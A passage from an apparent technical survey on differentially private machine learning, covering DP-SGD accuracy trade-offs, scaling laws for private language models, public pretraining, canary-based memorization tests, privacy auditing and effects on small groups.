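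This calculation is only an illustration. It ignores the optimizer, which rescales the updates, and the learning-rate schedule, which gives some steps more weight than others. It also ignores how gradients shrink and change direction as the model learns. Finally, it treats a signal equal to the noise as the threshold for learning, although a model might need several times that signal to answer a question reliably, or less if it has already partly learned the answer.

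How well the gradients align with the fact probably matters most. A sequence of 1,024 tokens may devote only one sentence to a given fact, but clipping applies to the gradient of the whole sequence. If a tenth of each clipped gradient points towards the fact, it takes nearly 480 sequences to match the noise. A text that fills the entire sequence and recurs word for word would need a number much closer to 48.

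The group privacy bound for VaultGemma no longer limits learning once a fact appears in thirteen records, but the noise added in training may still prevent learning until the fact appears in tens or hundreds. Only experiments with facts of known frequency, described in a later section, can show where learning begins.

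## Average performance in matched training runs

If privacy noise mainly hides information that only a few records support, a private model should still do reasonably well on average. Researchers have tested this directly by training the same model on the same data with and without differential privacy, most thoroughly with image classifiers. The private classifiers overfit very little, but they fit all data less well, including their own training data.

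### Less overfitting, more underfitting

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 40-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. They used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation, and kept ε at 8. They started with plain DP-SGD and added one technique at a time.

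| Technique added | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (batches of 256) | 51.2% | 50.8% | 0.4 |
| Normalization within each image | 67.9% | 66.3% | 1.6 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 73.4% | 70.0% | 3.4 |
| Standardized weights | 74.7% | 71.2% | 3.5 |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 79.4% | 78.4% | 1.0 |
| Averaging the parameters over training | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 |

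An ordinary network of this design classifies more than 95% of new images correctly, so its generalization gap is at most five points. Private training therefore narrowed the gap by about three points at most, while accuracy on new images fell by about 15 points. The private network was less accurate on its training images than an ordinary network is on new ones. The ordinary figure comes from earlier work with a different training recipe, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is far too large for the recipe to explain.

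Other results from the same experiments point to underfitting. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, lowered both training and validation accuracy. The noise level that gave the best validation accuracy also gave the best training accuracy. The gap between training and validation accuracy widened as larger batches improved the fit, so weak private models have tiny gaps partly because they have learned so little.

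Experiments on medical images show the same pattern. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, had to stop their ordinary training runs early to prevent overfitting, but saw no overfitting in the private ones. Early stopping prevents overfitting with much less loss of performance, though. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, a network trained from scratch scored 87.3% without privacy and 78.7% at ε = 8. The score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Kulynych and colleagues also found that private training greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance for the group with the lowest accuracy in a set of celebrity photographs.

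### Why large batches and long training help

DP-SGD adds noise before dividing by the batch size B, so a larger batch spreads the same noise over more records. The noise-batch ratio, σ/B, measures how much noise remains after averaging.

Larger batches include each record more often, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. It rises slowly at first, because protecting even a record that appears in a single batch takes a certain amount of noise, so σ can't be very small however rarely records appear. Increasing the batch size from that point spreads nearly the same noise over more records. Eventually σ has to grow almost in proportion to B, and larger batches no longer help.

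In one set of CIFAR-10 runs with batches of 4,096, De and colleagues got the best results with σ at about 3, a ratio of noise to batch size of 0.0007. Matching that ratio with batches of 256 would require a σ of 0.19, which is far too little noise for ε = 8.

The number of steps involves a similar trade-off. Each extra step gives the model another chance to learn, but it also uses privacy budget, so every step needs more noise. In the same runs, accuracy peaked at about 2,500 steps, or roughly 230 passes through the data, and then fell. In ordinary training, accuracy almost always keeps rising with more steps. When De and colleagues increased the batch size further, the best number of steps stayed about the same, so the best number of passes grew in proportion to the batch size.

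The altered copies in the table are crops and mirror images. Ordinary training usually uses one randomly altered copy of each picture, but this lowered accuracy in private training. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients from 16 altered copies of the same picture before clipping, so the picture still counted as one record and the extra copies used no privacy budget.

With batches of 16,384 and 32 altered copies of each image, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10's official test set, compared with an earlier record of 71.7%. Klause and colleagues soon combined these techniques with one of their own and reached 82.5%. The improvement took a lot of computation. For a 50-layer network, each private step took about nine times as long as an ordinary one. De and colleagues also tuned their settings on the same data without counting the tuning runs towards ε, so the full procedure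 had a weaker privacy guarantee than the final run alone.

The techniques worked less reliably on medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in 80% of their CheXpert experiments but did not help on EyePACS, a set of about 35,000 retinal photographs. They had fixed training at 20 passes through the data, so the larger batch left only about 170 steps on EyePACS, which can be too few for the model to learn. When they allowed more passes, larger batches helped one of the model types.

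### Scaling laws for private language models

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its size and the amount of training data and computation. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues worked out such laws for private training. They trained BERT models, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They kept the batch at 1,024 sequences and tried 18 noise-batch ratios as well as no noise. For any combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, they could then calculate the required ratio with privacy accounting software and read the expected loss off their fitted curves.

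The table gives some of their predictions. The compute column shows the number of arithmetic operations beyond which more computation brings little or no improvement.

| Records | ε | Useful compute | Best model size (parameters) | Best batch | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
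| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.36 |

A developer training at ε = 4 can reach the same loss as a run at ε = 64 by using ten times as many records. Predictions for smaller datasets show almost exactly the same tradeoff. Collecting more data is therefore an alternative to weakening the privacy guarantee.

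More computation can make up for limited data or privacy budget only up to a point. Once the batch is so large that σ has to rise along with it, more computation no longer lowers the noise-batch ratio. McKenna and colleagues put this limit at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), for N records and T steps. With small batches, raising ε or adding data does little because σ is already close to its minimum. Raising compute together with either ε or the amount of data keeps lowering the ratio.

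This also explains why the best private model is small. The computation needed for training is about

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

Private training needs much larger batches than ordinary training, which leaves less of the same total computation for model size. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters and the best ordinary one about 10 billion. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically needs between 1,000 and 100,000. At these privacy budgets, making the model larger eventually stops helping, even with unlimited computation.

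Weakening the privacy guarantee barely changes this. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. In another comparison, McKenna and colleagues found that a 335-million-parameter model with a batch size of 1,295, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, had a poor predicted loss at most privacy budgets.

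McKenna and colleagues trained for less than one pass through their data, so their predicted losses effectively assume fresh text throughout and do not show how much a model would overfit through repetition. But the recommended settings often need many passes, about 240 for 10 million records and ε = 4. The method also assumes that only the noise-batch ratio matters, not the batch size itself. When they checked this with their smallest model, smaller batches did better than larger ones at the same medium or high ratio, and the team could not explain why.

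*VaultGemma* tested a refined version of the laws on a model with one billion parameters. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, but the model's benchmark scores, covered in a later section, resemble those of nonprivate models from about five years earlier. One accurate prediction supports the method near those settings, but it is little evidence that the method works for small datasets with hundreds of passes.

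### Public pretraining

A model trained privately from scratch has to learn everything from noisy gradients. Most private systems avoid this by starting with a model already trained without privacy on public data, then fine-tuning it (training it further) with DP-SGD on the private records.

Pretraining led to much higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. De and colleagues reached 32.4% when training from scratch at ε = 8, and later work raised this only to 39.4%. When they started from a network pretrained on four billion labelled images, they reached 86.7% at the same ε and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% when they fine-tuned the same network without privacy. Leonard Berrada and colleagues have since reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

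Pretraining helps because the model has already learned what edges, objects or sentences look like, so private training only has to adjust how it uses those features. Many records can support that smaller adjustment, so a useful signal emerges after fewer noisy steps. For ImageNet, De and colleagues trained only the network's final layer, which kept noise out of the pretrained features. On most other image sets, adjusting every layer worked better.

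Language models show similar gains. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 to turn structured data into sentences, and scored the results by their overlap with human-written sentences (BLEU). At ε = 6.8 the scores rose with model size, from 38.5 for the smallest to 43.8 for the largest, compared with 48.1 without privacy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions from lists of facts. Its BLEU score was 58.2 at ε = 3 and 63.4 at ε = 8.

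These results are now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2019, and neither paper tried to protect the pretraining data as well, as VaultGemma later did. Each row of the table compares private and ordinary training of the same model. Scores are comparable within a row but not between tasks.

| Task | Public pretraining data | ε | Private | Ordinary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
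| ImageNet (De and colleagues) | 4 billion images | 8 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 1.8 |
| Places-365, scenes (De and colleagues) | 300 million images | 8 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 1.9 |
| MNLI (Yu and colleagues) | Text | 6.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| Restaurant descriptions (Li and colleagues) | Text | 8 | 63.4 | 69.7 | 6.3 |
| Chest X-rays (Mokhtari and colleagues) | None | 8 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 8.6 |
| Chest X-rays (Mokhtari and colleagues) | ImageNet | 8 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 5.0 |
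| Retinal photographs (Mokhtari and colleagues) | None | 8 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| Retinal photographs (Mokhtari and colleagues) | ImageNet | 8 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 2.8 |

The larger pretrained models usually did better in private fine-tuning, while McKenna and colleagues recommend smaller models. These findings are compatible because their scaling laws cover training from scratch with a fixed amount of computation, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already had most of its training, without noise.

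### The dispute over public pretraining

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that this approach hides both a privacy cost and the source of the accuracy.

The privacy objection is that public data are often personal. GPT-2 can output the phone number of a man who included it in a document sent to the government. If a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving, the model may still output the man's number, because the guarantee covers only the messages. People also publish information by accident, or others publish it about them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that explaining the guarantee better would not be enough, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand and adding a class of unprotected data makes it harder.

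Their objection about accuracy is that the test data overlap with the public pretraining data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize cats and aeroplanes before private training begins. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any training on that dataset, which amounts to ε = 0. A high score after private fine-tuning may therefore reflect progress in ordinary pretraining. Data that need protection, such as medical scans, may look nothing like data on the public web.

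Third, they argue that the best pretrained models are often too large to run on a phone, so users have to send their data to a company's servers. Private fine-tuning protects the people in the training data but not these users.

Berrada and colleagues replied to the second objection in 2023 by fine-tuning on medical images, including CheXpert. On CheXpert they reached 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 93.7% for the best published non-private result. A later version of *Position* accepts this as evidence that public pretraining can help in specialized fields, but notes that the experiments did not include a model trained from scratch for comparison.

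Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, made that comparison, and their results partly support both sides. Pretraining on everyday photographs helped with medical images. On chest X-rays it added four points to the private score and almost nothing to the non-private one, so it mostly made up for the noise added for privacy. On retinal photographs it added more than 20 points with or without privacy, so most of that gain came from better features. At ε = 1, a simple classifier scored 77.4% on chest X-rays using hand-designed features, which required no public data, and 77.3% using features from a large network pretrained on two billion web images. For these two datasets, the claim that pretraining is useless in sensitive fields is wrong, but CIFAR-10 scores clearly exaggerate how much it helps.

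None of this answers the objection about privacy. Developers could pretrain only on curated text or on data whose owners have consented, but much of pretraining's value seems to come from its enormous scale. They could also pretrain with differential privacy, as Google did with VaultGemma, and accept a much less capable model.

### PATE and DP-FTRL

De and colleagues name PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), developed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, as the other main approach besides DP-SGD that works reasonably well for training neural networks privately. A developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains an ordinary "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public examples, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each record can influence only one teacher, so it can change at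 most one vote on each example.

PATE needs no clipping and allows any kind of teacher, but it requires unlabelled public data and works better for classification than for generating text. It also needs enough data for every teacher to learn the task. If only one teacher has seen an unusual case, the others will probably outvote it even before noise is added, so PATE is no better suited to rare examples.

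DP-FTRL, which Peter Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021, clips gradients as DP-SGD does but adds noise that is correlated across steps. This noise partly cancels from one step to the next, so in a single pass through the data the total noise grows much more slowly than in DP-SGD, which draws fresh noise at every step.

DP-FTRL's privacy guarantee does not depend on choosing records at random. This suits training on phones, which are available only when they are charging and online, and Google has used the method for its keyboard's word predictions. DP-SGD gets part of its protection from random sampling, so it has the advantage when a developer holds all the data and can sample it properly, especially at small ε.

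## Memorization tests with planted text

A model can have a small generalization gap and still have memorized one customer's phone number, because the gap is an average that a single record hardly affects. To test for this, researchers plant artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data and check whether the trained model has memorized them. Because the researchers choose each secret at random and control the number of copies, a model that has memorized a secret must have learned it from those copies.

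### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the method. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They then calculated how likely the model considered this sentence and every version of it with a different nine-digit number, and ranked the billion versions from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

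exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion possible secrets, the first term is 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 million | 10.0 |
| 500 million | 1.0 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who works down the list. A number that was never in the training data has a random rank, so its exposure reaches x or more with probability 2⁻ˣ. Its typical exposure is 1, and it reaches 10 or more about once in a thousand tries. In the experiment above, the planted number ranked first.

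Ranking every possibility is too slow for longer secrets such as credit card numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the rank by fitting a smooth curve to the model's scores for a sample of alternatives. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the theoretical maximum when the canary scores far better than the alternatives. In a test with about a billion possible secrets, their search algorithm always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

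Methods for reducing overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, had no measurable effect on exposure. Memorization began during the first pass through the data, long before the model overfitted. The number of copies needed for memorization varied widely. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary after four copies. In Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests text in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences, 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10.

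### Private training with a meaningless ε

Carlini and colleagues then trained the small model with DP-SGD on data containing one canary. They used two optimizers, plain SGD and RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
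| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private, RMSProp | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| Private, RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, SGD | ∞ | 2.11 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary, SGD | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary, RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An attacker would have to try about 144 million numbers before reaching the planted one with the model trained at an ε of a billion, even though an ε that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The ordinary RMSProp model ranked the planted number first. The private model's test loss was only about 8% higher than the ordinary model's.

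Underfitting cannot fully explain the private models' low exposures. The ordinary SGD model predicted text much worse than the private model with ε = 10⁹, but it memorized more of the canary. The private exposures could be mostly chance, since a number that was never planted would reach an exposure of 3.2 about one time in nine. However, all seven private runs scored above 1, the typical value for an unplanted number, which could reflect slight memorization or a canary that happened to be easy to predict.

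### Repeated secrets in newer language models

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, and Carlini and colleagues' results do not show which of the two protected the canary. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the two separately. They fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks, plus 800 canaries that each contained an email address or phone number. Each canary appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker prompted the model with the text just before the secret and succeeded if the output contained the secret.

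The table shows the smallest tested number of copies at which the attack recovered at least half of the canaries. The last two columns give accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Private, ε = 5 | MNLI, clipping only | MNLI, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
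| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never | 86% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never | 78% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never | 64% | 32% |

Clipping alone did not reliably reduce extraction. With ten copies of each canary, it cut Gemma-2's extraction rate from 88% to 41%. With 50 copies, it left VaultGemma's rate unchanged and raised Gemma-3's from 62% to 83%. When Noor and colleagues added noise, the attack failed in all 9,600 attempts. It also failed when they sampled ten answers for each canary, and in further tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8.

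At ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise protected secrets that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee does not explain this result, because at these settings the general group privacy bound guarantees nothing for secrets that appear four or more times.

Some of that protection probably came from poor learning. All three kinds of training used the same learning rate, batches of 64 and three passes through the data, which put private training at a disadvantage. The private VaultGemma did no better than guessing on MNLI, and a model that learns so little from its data can leak little of it. Gemma-2 provides the best evidence of protection because it kept most of its accuracy with private training and leaked heavily with ordinary training.

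Ten samples can also miss a memorized secret. If a model produces the secret 1% of the time, all ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. The probability-based tests that Cooper and colleagues describe need no sampling, because they calculate the secret's probability by passing the prompt and the known secret through the model together.

VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect data added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the new data. VaultGemma's developers tested the pretraining itself with real passages from the training data. A later section covers the results.

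A smaller test in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) is consistent with the main finding. The canary "My ID is 341752" appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary training brought its exposure close to the maximum of 19.9, while a method that gives sensitive tokens extra protection kept it much lower.

### Turning correct guesses into a lower bound on ε

Membership inference can detect weaker traces of a secret than extraction can, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the secret. It can also test whether a claimed ε is correct, which researchers call a privacy audit. If an attacker does better than the claimed ε allows, the true ε is larger.

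Suppose an attacker correctly flags a share TPR of the planted canaries and wrongly flags a share FPR of similar texts that were left out. The definition of differential privacy then implies

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attacker flags 20% of the planted canaries and 1% of the canaries left out of training, ε is at least about 3, before any allowance for sampling error. This audit gives a lower limit on ε, usually with 95% confidence, while the privacy proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the proof or the code has a mistake.

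Estimating these rates for a single canary can take hundreds of training runs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced a method that needs only one run.

1. Prepare many canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary by how strongly the model seems to remember it. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and skip the rest.
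4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that is too small to explain them.

As before, the ceiling on a single guess is e^ε / (e^ε + 1) if δ is ignored. All the canaries influence the same model, so the guesses are not independent. Steinke and colleagues prove that the auditor still cannot get more right than someone making independent guesses with that chance of success. For r guesses, with probability at least 1 − β,

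share correct ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + 1) + √(ln(1/β) / (2r))

For example, an auditor might get 800 of 1,000 guesses right. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.039, so the ceiling on a single guess is at least 76.1% and ε is at least 1.16.

The number of guesses in an audit limits how high a lower bound on ε it can establish. Even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 show only that ε is at least about 5.8, and showing that it is at least 10 takes about 66,000 guesses without an error. No practical audit could confirm a leak anywhere near the ε values that Carlini and colleagues reported, which were in the hundreds of millions.

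### How far audits fall below the proven bounds

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4. They measured a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, even though their attacker could see the model at every step of training.

The auditing method accounts for some of that gap. Steinke and colleagues' limit on correct guesses is exact for a procedure like the coin-flip survey, in which every answer is equally revealing. A result with Gaussian noise added usually reveals much less than it could in the worst case. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that one-run auditing underestimates ε even for a simple release with Gaussian noise, whatever settings the auditor chooses.

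*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to adjust canary images so that a model's memory of them is as easy as possible to detect. On differentially private classifiers with larger privacy budgets, these images gave higher lower bounds on privacy loss than random or mislabelled ones, but the improvement was less consistent at ε = 1.

Language models are harder to audit because nobody knows which planted text is easiest to detect after training. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) built canaries from tokens that never occur next to each other in the real data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they detected 49.6% of these canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 4.2% for the previous method. The formula above converts those rates to lower bounds of about 3.9 and 1.4, without allowing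 for sampling error.

Panda and colleagues audited a language model with a proven ε of 4 and measured an ε of about 1. The attacker could not see the model during training, insert artificial gradients or train comparison models. They believe this was the first audit of language model training to find substantial leakage under those restrictions.

Most audits require the auditor to plant canaries before training. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, propose using random strings already in web text, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones. The auditor can therefore test a finished model without retraining it.

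### Are the proofs pessimistic or the attacks weak?

One explanation for these gaps is that the usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees every intermediate model. Most real attackers see only the final model or its answers. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) gives a rough estimate of leakage for an attacker who sees only the final model, by treating the model as linear. The estimate predicted audit results well for image classifiers and for Gemma 2, a Google language model. It can be too low in specially constructed cases, so it isn't a guarantee.

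Translating ε into a concrete risk can overstate that risk further. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines state-level data from the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6. Under the standard calculation, an attacker's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points. The paper's calculation, which uses a fuller description of the same noise, limits the increase to 52 points. For an attacker trying to identify a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the limit is below 0.001 points. Random canaries resemble the disease example because they are almost impossible to guess without the model, so their failure to leak at ε near 10 is less surprising than the standard calculation suggests.

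But a strong enough attacker can reach the proven bound. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2021 that the standard analysis of DP-SGD is tight for the attacker it assumes, so proving a much smaller ε for the same training would require assuming a weaker attacker. *Beyond Membership* (2025) reports audits with artificial gradients that push the model in a constant direction at nearly the full clipping limit. On a dataset of shopping records, the measured leakage exceeded the proven ε for adding or removing a record. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the audits replaced one record with another, which can double ε.

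In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that some attacks are weak. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on emails from the energy company Enron with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. Each canary appeared once. They trained the private model for longer, until it predicted new emails about as well as the ordinary one, so underfitting was a much smaller concern than in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

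Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage with μ. Telling whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The proven upper bound on μ was about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often a record enters a batch. Both bounds are too high to guarantee any protection. They set the threshold for worrying leakage at a measured μ of 1.35, which corresponds to an attacker catching 75% of planted canaries with a 25% false-alarm rate.

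Five existing types of canary, including random tokens and Panda and colleagues' design, stayed below the threshold, so an auditor using only those would have missed the leak. Mitchell and colleagues' own canaries exceeded the threshold. They made them by asking a language model to write plausible company emails, with a setting that made unusual words more likely. The emails were strange enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary language for the model being tested to learn.

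Both explanations are therefore partly right. Even this tiny amount of noise substantially reduced measured leakage, and the best attack found far less leakage than the proof allowed. But a better choice of text was enough to find a leak that five other tests had missed, so when ε is large, a failed attack is only weak evidence that later attacks will also fail.

### Misleading tests of other defences

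This is a bigger problem for defences without a privacy proof. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five such defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) and found that the original evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten.

Many evaluations had averaged the attacker's success over all records. If a defence completely exposes 1% of people and perfectly hides everyone else, an attacker who guesses about the others is right 50.5% of the time overall, barely better than chance. Aerni and colleagues instead measured leakage for the most vulnerable records, using canaries to represent them. They also adapted their attacks to each defence, which the original tests had often not done.

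The original evaluations had also left out strong private baselines. Developers often reject DP-SGD because it reduces accuracy too much at small ε. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned it for high accuracy and accepted an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. None of the five defences achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and measured privacy. This is a good argument for DP-SGD with little noise as a practical defence, but the evidence that it protects privacy at such large ε is also empirical, and Mitchell and colleagues' canaries show how that evidence can change.

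### Deduplication and skipped tokens

Deduplication removes repeated passages before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. Removing copies can therefore prevent much verbatim repetition without adding noise.

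In Noor and colleagues' experiment, perfect deduplication might have prevented extraction as well as differential privacy did. They trained Gemma-2 without differential privacy on the same 50 canaries at different frequencies. The model revealed none of them when each appeared once and 98% when each appeared 50 times. Reducing every canary to a single copy would therefore have stopped the attack with little or no loss of accuracy.

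A model can still memorize text that appears only once, as one did with Carlini and colleagues' canary over many passes through a small dataset. A deduplication filter also keeps two different emails that contain the same phone number. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from each remaining record, including unusual ones. Deduplication helps differential privacy by reducing the number of records that contain the same secret.

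Another approach leaves some tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them at those positions. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave out about a quarter of the tokens. The skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token and will probably depart from the original text. The words just before a token determine whether it is skipped, so exact copies of a passage have the same gaps and the model can't learn the missing tokens from another copy.

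Hans and colleagues tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorized 84 articles word for word with the usual loss and none with the new loss.

The protection depends on how many tokens are skipped in a text and how easily the model can guess them. A 50-token passage has about 12 skipped tokens. If the model has an even chance of guessing each one, it completes the passage about once in 4,000 attempts, but if it guesses each with 90% accuracy, it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Short secrets may contain no skipped tokens at all. For a four-token code, the chance of this is about 32%, assuming the method skips each token independently. Near-copies with different wording before the secret can also have different tokens skipped, which lets the model learn the full text by combining them.

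Skipping tokens does little to hide whether a passage was in the data, because the model still learns from the other three quarters of it. Differential privacy limits the influence of the whole record, so it protects short secrets and guards against membership inference as well as recitation. But it reduces accuracy much more than skipping tokens does, because it adds noise to the updates.

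## Accuracy on small and atypical groups

The clipping and noise that keep a model from learning a phone number planted in a single record also weaken what it learns about small groups of people. Even with a thousand posts in a minority dialect to train on, a private model can do much worse on that dialect than an ordinary model would.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared models trained with and without differential privacy on datasets in which some groups were much smaller than others. They aimed for ε below 10, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

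| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Below 10 (target) | Larger loss on darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no loss on the standard dialect, a large one on the other |
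| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Small loss on large classes, much larger on small ones |
| Handwritten digits | About 6,000 of most digits | 500 eights | 6.23 | Twos fell from 99% to 98%, eights from 97% to 77% |

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) later put the accuracy gap on faces at about 12 percentage points. In a related test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to estimate age from 60,000 faces and divided the results into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. Groups with low accuracy under ordinary training also lost the most, a pattern Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call "the poor become poorer".

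The tweet experiment is weaker evidence about dialect than it first appears, because it mainly tested how well a private model learns the meaning of a rare symbol. The private model learned too slowly on the original tweets, so the researchers added an emoji to 90% of them. The emoji depended on both the dialect and the sentiment, so a model could predict the sentiment from the emoji alone. Each emoji for African-American English would have appeared in about 450 tweets, and each one for the standard dialect in about 27,000.

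The species experiment used batches of only 32 images because the images were too large to fit more in memory. With a noise multiplier of 0.6, the ratio of noise multiplier to batch size was about 0.019, about 26 times the ratio that worked best for De and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly rare, so class size alone did not determine how much accuracy a class lost.

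In another experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simulated federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's text and sends back only the changes. They used posts from 80,000 Reddit users, who had written 247 posts each on average. The private and ordinary models both predicted the next word correctly about 18% of the time, but the private model used a smaller vocabulary. Compared with the ordinary model, it did worse for users whose posts contained 500 to 1,000 different words, much better for users with tiny vocabularies, and about equally well for those with large ones. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the average hardly changed. The noise multiplier was only about 0.01, far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so clipping probably caused much of the difference.

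### Why clipping and noise do more harm together

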